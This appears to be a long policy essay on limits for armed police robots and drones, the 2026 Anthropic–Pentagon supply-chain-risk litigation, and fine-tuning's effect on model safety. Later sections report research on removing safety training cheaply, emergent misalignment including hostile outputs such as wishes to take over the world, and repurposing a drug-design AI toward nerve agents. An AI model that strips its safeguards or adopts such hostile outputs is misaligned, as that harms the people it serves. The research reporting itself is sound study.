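In New York City, Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a bill on April 30, 2026, that would apply only to the police. It would bar them from using or threatening to use an armed robot, or using any robot in a way "that can likely cause physical injury". The wording closely follows a fifteen-line proposal from 2021, which Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* described as probably the first of its kind in the country. The police department's own policy already bans arming robots, so the bill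 would mainly stop a future commissioner from changing that policy on their own. But the bill explicitly excludes drones, according to Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026), so it would not stop the police from using one to deliver a bomb.

To close gaps of this kind, EFF called in June 2026 for laws that bar both drones and robots from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. It also said that cities and states should not buy armed machines. It considered San Francisco's ban too narrow because the ban covers only deadly force by robots. One of its reasons was a company's plan to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The drones would crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him.

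On November 30, 2026, EFF repeated its call for legislation in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), which warned that many Americans have no law protecting them from armed police machines. Atlanta was then considering such a law, the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, which Councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari had introduced (WSB-TV, *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate*, 2026). Human authority alone would not prevent a repeat of what happened in Dallas, because people there made every decision and steered the robot.

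### Dallas under each rule

None of these rules applied to Dallas in 2016. If they had, the results would have differed widely:

| Rule | The killing of Micah Johnson | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AB 481, with an approved policy limited to bomb disposal and opening doors | Delayed by at least 30 days, so in effect forbidden | Killing is a new purpose, which needs a public vote |
| San Francisco's first policy | Permitted | Lives were at risk, the police had considered alternatives, and the chief approved |
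| San Francisco's ban | Forbidden | It rules out deadly force by robot |
| North Dakota's drone law | Permitted | The robot did not fly |
| California's AB 2681 | Forbidden | The robot carried a weapon, and police had no exception |
| Massachusetts H 5444 | Permitted, if Johnson was an imminent threat | Police may use armed robots against imminent threats |
| New York City's 2026 bill | Forbidden | It covers any armed police robot |
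| EFF's proposal | Forbidden | It rules out all bodily harm |

The effect Ronen's amendment would have had in Dallas is less clear. It would have changed nothing if hours of negotiation counted as trying an alternative, but if the police also had to try tear gas, they would have had to risk Johnson coming out shooting.

The result under AB 481 also depends on what the council had approved. San Francisco's draft allowed robots in "critical incidents" and "exigent circumstances". If Dallas had approved a similar list that didn't mention deadly force, its police would have argued that a standoff with a gunman was such an incident. A vague policy can satisfy the duty to get approval and still leave the decision to use deadly force to the officers at the scene.

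In the Maine standoff, state police used a robot's explosive charge to bring down a wall, not to kill Michael Grendell. A ban covering only deadly force might not have stopped them, since they could say they had aimed at the house. New York's wording about likely injury would probably have covered it. Under the Massachusetts bill, the police could have pointed out that Grendell was shooting at them.

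An outright ban would prevent the first use and any later ones, but people could die in the rare case where every alternative is worse. The Massachusetts exception avoids that risk but lets police use the same method again whenever they judge a threat to be imminent. A better design would combine San Francisco's short list of senior officers with emergency approval that lapses after one incident, so that the council votes before any second use. David Brown could still have acted in Dallas under that rule.

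### Whether police comply with AB 481

Approval in advance works only if somebody later checks what the police did. Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, examined the websites of all 58 California sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, about a fifth, had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. (One footnote lists nine sheriffs as having done so, but another lists two of them, Kern and Monterey, as missing the 2022 report.) Eight sheriffs and two police departments had no visible policy. Many of the available reports omitted why police had used the equipment, which a council needs to know to notice a new purpose.

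Lindsay-Poland and Tu work for the American Friends Service Committee, which campaigns against militarized policing, but anyone can check their findings on a public website. A more serious limitation is that they measured whether departments posted reports, not whether they kept to approved uses. A department may keep to those uses but forget to post its report, or post a report that omits a use.

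Official evidence suggests that even the count of 16 police departments is too high. It includes Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the city's police failed to detail when, why and how they had used military equipment. It also includes Santa Ana, where police admitted in August 2025 to two years of noncompliance, according to KFI AM 640's *Santa Ana Police Admit Noncompliance with Military Equipment Law* (2025). The department had written its reports for 2023 and 2024 but had not published them.

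The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC, 2022) found "significant non-compliance" in how the first draft policies described authorized uses. *AFSC letter to California AG Bonta on noncompliance with AB481* (2024) added that the vast majority of policies named no independent body to oversee them, and that Fresno County's named the sheriff. In 2025, AFSC wrote that some councils took their duties seriously and others "rubber stamped" whatever the police gave them.

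Police can also dispute what the law covers. San Francisco's department left 375 semi-automatic assault rifles out of the draft it sent to the Board in November 2022, because the chief considered them "standard-issue service weapons", which the law exempts. Critics said the exemption did not cover assault rifles. The annual report covers only listed equipment, so residents would not learn from it how officers had used the rifles if they were left out.

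After San Francisco's well-publicized vote, the police missed the end-of-2023 deadline for their first annual report, as Preston complained in 48 Hills (2024). In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the city's own limits on police technology. The department's policy manager, Asja Steeves, warned colleagues that "Prop. E does not supersede state law", according to the Washington Examiner's *SFPD in trouble over buying and using drones illegally*. She suggested they might wait until after the election to start the AB 481 process, to "stay out of the political fray".

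The police acquired six drones that May without the Board's approval, the American Friends Service Committee reported in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*. In August, Chief Scott said at a press conference covered by Mission Local (2024) that the department was complying fully, and he pointed to an ordinance before the Board. But the law requires approval before the purchase, and the ordinance was still pending. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2024) passed the drone policy on September 24.

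Two years later, Lipton and Hussain wrote in *EFF to San Francisco Police* (2026) that the police had expanded their use of drones beyond the documented policy. They feared that a new draft would allow general surveillance of the city. The Board can still refuse, and it approved the department's 2025 equipment report in its *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026). Refusing was already harder in September 2024 than it would have been in May, because the supervisors would have had to ground drones that the police were flying and showing to reporters.

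## Limits set by the supplier: usage policies and the Anthropic–Pentagon case

A company can limit what police and armies do with its product by refusing to supply it for certain uses. The company usually knows the product better than a city council does, and it needs no public hearing to act. But it doesn't answer to the people affected by those uses, and it can drop the limit whenever it likes. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop two such limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, and courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful.

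### Robots and drones

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, maker of the four-legged robot Spot, and five other robotics companies published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review how customers planned to use them "when possible". They did not object to technology that governments already used for defense and law enforcement. The pledge therefore did not cover a bomb-disposal robot like the one in Dallas, whose maker sold a shotgun to go with it.

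A seller's terms can't physically stop a buyer. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot it had bought and let people drive the robot around a gallery over the internet, although its maker, Boston Dynamics, objected.

Axon, which makes the Taser, had an ethics advisory board of outside experts. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools, a much wider use than the one the board had just rejected. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members resigned. Because the board could only advise, Axon kept the power to decide, including whether to resume the project.

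In 2026 the chief executive of Skydio, an American drone maker that sells to police and the military, backed away from the idea that manufacturers should set such limits. Fewer limits would suit his company's business, but his position still raises the fair question of why an engineer or an executive should decide what a police department may lawfully do.

### AI companies loosen their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm and listed "military and warfare" among them. The revised policy still banned using its services to "develop or use weapons" or injure people, but it no longer mentioned the military. An army could now use ChatGPT to summarize maintenance reports without breaking the rules. It was less clear whether using it to compare possible targets would count as using a weapon.

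Meta's policy for Llama, an open-weight model, prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for American defense and national security agencies and their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The policy still prohibited these uses for everyone else.

After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it replaced its AI principles with a version that has no such list. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and due diligence to keep the technology in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

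These companies had some good reasons to widen the permitted uses. A ban on everything military also rules out translation and medical planning, which a government may reasonably want. But each company made the change on its own authority, and none had to publish evidence that its models were fit for the new uses. Customers and citizens who had relied on the old limit had no say in the decision. A supplier's limit is therefore much easier to remove than a law.

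### Different limits for different customers

A supplier can also offer the same model under different limits. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A defender and an attacker may use identical words when asking a model to find a flaw in a piece of software, so it makes sense to check who is asking.

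Anthropic had done something similar for the government. Judge Rita Lin describes the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection:

- training, which makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions;
- safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene;
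- a usage policy, by which customers agree not to use Claude for certain things.

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker forms of some of these. Its monitoring records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, among other activities, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual prohibitions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

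Sorting customers this way can give them too little access or too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version. A customer can also end up with too much access, because a supplier that vets it once has approved the organization, not each use, and the organization may later find other uses for the model.

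### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two prohibitions were in force throughout, and Lin found no sign that anyone in the Pentagon had called them a security risk.

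In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

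An operation abroad made the disagreement worse after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in it. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with him, nevertheless took the executive's question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software.

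Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

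Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

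### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had relied on two similar-sounding statutes. Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases, both on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
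| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling so far | Designation set aside on August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

#### Lin's rulings in March and August

On March 26 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* introduced the case as part of an important public debate over whether the government or a private company decides what an AI tool can safely do. The injunction did not settle that debate, and it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

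Her final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every issue. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less drastic measures, and its rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

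Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a fair hearing first. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic having become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected outright only one of Anthropic's legal theories, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

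#### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The other case went worse for Anthropic. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

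In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. Their opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), says that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that keep it from doing certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a company can pose a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

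Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. She thought that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had enforced its terms openly, so in her view it did not fit the definition. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has her arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" it, apparently because someone left out the word "not".)

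The majority has a reasonable textual argument. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading any developer could pose a supply chain risk if the Pentagon wanted one of the refused tasks. CCIA, an association of technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA has an interest in the matter because its members sell to the government, but Henderson saw the same problem. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

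#### Why the courts disagreed about free speech

Lin found unconstitutional retaliation and the appeals court found none, a disagreement that the difference between the statutes does not explain. Both relied on the timeline. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a $200 million agreement, so its speech could not have provoked the Pentagon. In the long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he describes the dispute as essentially contractual. Lin noted that the two prohibitions were just as old, and that the Pentagon had accepted them for two years without calling them a risk.

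The punishments are better evidence than either timeline, since neither timeline can settle the matter when Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a contract refusal and public criticism. Excluding Claude from military systems is roughly what one would expect after a failed negotiation over military use. A ban at every federal agency and a boycott by every defense contractor, which Lin was also considering, are much harder to explain that way.

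Lin and the majority in Washington also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse the Pentagon for acting before it heard from Anthropic, but the majority held that the need to move quickly allowed it. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's reply, and refused on June 3 to change its decision.

#### Where the cases stand

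On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

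In the meantime, Anthropic has beaten one designation but is still subject to the other. Lin's ruling protects its business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defense contractors. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of work that contractors do for the Pentagon.

### What the courts left open

Lin did not decide whether the 2018 law covered Anthropic, because only the D.C. Circuit can review that. She also did not rule on Anthropic's claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint or that the company had a property interest in its contracts. She did not hold that the Pentagon had to accept the two prohibitions, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

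The appeals court ruled only on the exclusion under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the decisions conflict less on that point than the headlines suggested. The court did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had made a mistake about the advance notice that the statute requires, because it treated any such mistake as harmless. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute gave the Pentagon no authority.

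No court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets, or which kinds of surveillance of Americans are legal. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act went untested, so it is unclear whether the government could force an AI company to supply a model without its usual limits. Both courts assumed that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but they disagreed about what else the Pentagon could do to a company that refused.

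### The case for "all lawful uses"

Whether a supplier ought to forbid a lawful use is a separate question from whether the Pentagon acted legally. The government's side of it combines an argument about democracy with one about reliability:

1. In a democracy, elected officials and the laws they make determine how the military may act.
2. A company that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment above theirs, although no voter can remove its executives.
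3. Commanders must know before an operation that their tools will work, and a supplier's restrictions leave them in doubt.
4. Contracts for military AI should therefore permit every lawful use.

The first premise is right, and Amodei accepted it in his public refusal. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The second complaint is weaker. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over military operations, but a supplier that withholds its product vetoes an operation only if nobody else can provide a substitute. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The complaint has more force once the military depends on a product, as it did when Claude was reportedly running inside Maven during a war. Replacing it takes months, and until then the supplier's terms can constrain commanders. That is a good reason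 to negotiate the terms before building a system around the model, and to keep an alternative ready.

On reliability, the Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no basis for this. A deployed model is a fixed set of parameters, Anthropic has no access to it on military systems, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lawfare's coverage of the July hearing before Lin describes this as a fear of undisclosed guardrails that express the company's private morality.

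The appeals court took the fear about future versions seriously because the Pentagon can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it and decide when to install it. Some risk remains, because testing can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. An "all lawful uses" clause would not remove the risk either, because a company that meant to sabotage its model could sign the clause and do it anyway.

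Uncertainty about the contract is a better argument. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. "Mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary, and an officer with minutes to act shouldn't have to ask a company's lawyers where it lies. Joel Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this point for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. A precise definition in the contract would remove much, but probably not all, of the uncertainty.

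The conclusion also relies too heavily on lawfulness, because a use can be lawful without anyone having reviewed it, as the Dallas killing showed. An "all lawful uses" clause removes the supplier as a reviewer without naming another. The Pentagon has its own reviewers, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires senior approval for most such weapons, so uses may still be reviewed under the clause. But the Pentagon wrote that directive and can waive or rewrite it.

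### The case for the supplier's limits

Anthropic's position also rests on several premises, and they support different conclusions:

1. The developer knows from training and testing where its model fails, and it judges the model unfit for certain uses.
2. A company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers dangerous, and a buyer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere.
3. The law does not yet prevent some harmful uses that AI has made practical.
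4. A supplier may therefore exclude those uses by contract, and it should.

#### The developer's knowledge

Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals were based on an understanding of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess how the Pentagon conducts operations. He argued publicly that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". This argument is strong when applied to lethal autonomous warfare, because a model that misidentifies a target may kill the wrong people before anyone can correct it. A company that has seen its model make mistakes shouldn't certify it for that use.

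But the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic about how Claude performs at a particular military task. It runs its own evaluations with prompts that imitate the intended uses, and Anthropic neither supervises them nor sees the prompts. The argument from reliability would also no longer hold if the models improved enough. A developer that prohibits a use because its model is unreliable should state what test results would end the prohibition. Otherwise the customer has reason to suspect that the real objection is moral.

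The objection to using Claude for surveillance is mostly moral and legal. Anthropic also warned of a technical failure, in which Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But a model that did exactly what its operators wanted could be more worrying, because it would make mass surveillance effective.

#### Freedom of contract

The second premise does not depend on Anthropic being right about its model, because a company can decline a sale even for poor reasons. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and that freedom answers most of the complaint about unelected executives.

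A supplier's limit is also a weak protection for anyone else, because customers can look for a supplier whose terms suit them. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon on the day the government cut ties with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater", though he was talking about a competitor, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. One company's refusal keeps its own product out of a use, but it stops the use only if every other capable supplier also refuses or the alternatives are noticeably worse.

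#### Gaps in the law

The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. If the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic's prohibition on it would have made very little difference to either side.

Anthropic argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. Amodei noted publicly that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Analysts could never read more than a fraction of these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Each purchase might be lawful even though the result looked very much like mass surveillance. This is purpose drift caused by new capability, as with Sweden's phone records.

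A supplier is not necessarily the right body to fill this gap. Congress could prohibit the use for every agency and every model, with a definition that courts could interpret, whereas a contract binds only its parties, who can change it in private. Anthropic's two prohibitions make most sense as a stopgap until legislators decide, and the Pentagon's demand would have removed them before legislators had decided.

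How long such limits last will depend partly on the rehearing. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That company could still prohibit a use in its usage policy, but if it enforced the prohibition against the Pentagon, it could lose all its military business, including sales unrelated to the prohibited use.

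## Fine-tuned models: changing what a model is for after release

A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model, but many customers can also fine-tune it, and this further training can weaken safeguards that the developer built in and tested. Suppose the hospital whose doctors approved a model for summarizing patients' notes fine-tunes it on a few thousand of its own summaries to teach it local abbreviations. The task is the same, but the doctors' approval relied on tests of the old version.

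Each training example pairs an input, such as a patient's notes, with the answer the model should give. A computer calculates how probable that answer is under the current parameters, adjusts the parameters slightly to make it more probable, and moves on to the next examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe this as a search for the change Δθ to the original parameters θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

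−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's input in example i, sᵢ the system's standing instructions, aᵢ the desired answer, and p the probability that the adjusted model gives that answer. The sum covers only the new examples. Nothing in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests, so the effects of earlier safety training last only if the new adjustments happen not to undo them.

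A method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. It needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, so people can fine-tune models on a good home computer.

Someone may retrain a model to do harm, retrain it for a harmless purpose and accidentally damage its safeguards, or give it a new job without retraining it. An approver needs different evidence in each case.

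### Retraining a model to do harm

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, designs drugs with an AI program called MegaSyn, which normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous molecules. For a security conference in 2021, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues reversed that goal and had the program look for molecules similar to VX, a nerve agent. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, it proposed 40,000 substances, including VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina said that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before."

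The result, published in 2022, was a list of predictions. Nobody made the molecules, and making a nerve agent also takes materials and skills. But the project is a very clear case of repurposing, and the scientists needed no outside permission because their company owned the software.

Chatbots usually refuse dangerous requests because developers train them to. Qi and colleagues measured how much effort it takes to undo that training. They collected 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 1.8 percent of the requests. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, it did so for 88.8 percent. For Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, the rate rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with ten examples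 and to 80 percent with a hundred.

Both models are long out of date, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. The difference in scale is still worth knowing. Ten examples removed most of the safeguards that developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train in.

Image models show how widely people use fine-tuning once it is easy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 variants tagged "celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share variants of open-weight image models. Nearly all were apparently meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person, and users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some of the most popular variants were trained on around 200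 pictures of a person, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20, and training could take as little as 15 minutes.

The researchers then examined 2,083 deepfake variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing models. Of these, 96 percent depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. They could not count the sexual images made with the variants, because users download the models and run them on their own computers. Tags are a poor guide to how many variants were meant for making sexual images, because Civitai banned such images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. The count of deepfake variants is also probably too low, since it leaves out variants trained and shared privately.

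### Harmless data, weaker safeguards

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the two chatbots on harmless data. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct does the same for questions about images. One pass through each collection made both models more willing to answer the 330 harmful requests:

| Model | Training data | Most harmful answers before | After |
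|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Researchers offer two explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The model may forget that training as it learns something else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Being helpful and being harmless can also conflict, and fine-tuning on datasets such as Alpaca rewards only helpfulness. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. With 500 such examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer 19.7 percent of the time, more than three times as often as before any fine-tuning.

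A 2025 study by Rim and colleagues found a smaller effect than Qi and colleagues did. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the study showed that benign fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51 percent in dense models, which use all their parameters for every calculation. The two studies used different models and tests, so the smaller number is weak evidence that developers have solved the problem.

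The hospital's doctors could easily miss this kind of damage. If they repeated their original check on a few hundred summaries, they would probably find that the summaries had improved, but they wouldn't be testing how the model responds to harmful requests, such as how to poison someone. The weakened safeguards might do no harm as long as the model only summarized notes. They would matter if the hospital later used it to answer patients' questions, and by then the staff might think of it as a model that doctors had already tested twice.

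### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. Some answers expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of broad misbehavior caused by training on a narrow task.

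The rate of hostile answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team had picked its eight main questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior. The misalignment rate was 20 percent on those questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with a broader test. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions. They trained one copy of each model on flawed code and another on secure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of the flawed code from the ordinary damage of fine-tuning. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on flawed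 code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

GPT-4o misbehaved again, and its results worsened most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points. But of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B misbehaved in both training runs, and three others did so in one. Larger models tended to be more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), although a few very large models account for most of that pattern.

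In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write flawed code well before it misbehaved elsewhere. Stopping training early prevented the wider misbehavior in five of seven runs while preserving at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is preventable.

Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment gives less reason for confidence than the results with code. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models did worse on a test about harm, and stopping the training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill being taught. The comparison with code is slightly unfair, since the test partly measures what the reckless advice had taught directly. Someone could still have a good reason to train a model this way, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a tool that gives medical students convincing wrong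 advice to see whether they notice. A medical school could approve that use but not want the same model to grade the students' answers.

Other research in 2026 found the effect with more kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models narrowly trained on medicine, finance or sports. Of each model's 1,344 answers to prompts outside those subjects, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent were misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately across eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can misclassify a model as malicious when it has only become less capable.

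Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as brittle and suggests that it may partly reflect quirks of the training data and the tests. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. But when the researchers evened out a superficial feature of the data without changing its meaning, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behavior. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about repair. The researchers tested every combination of 12 kinds of harmful training and 12 kinds of corrective training, and misaligned answers became rare in most cases.

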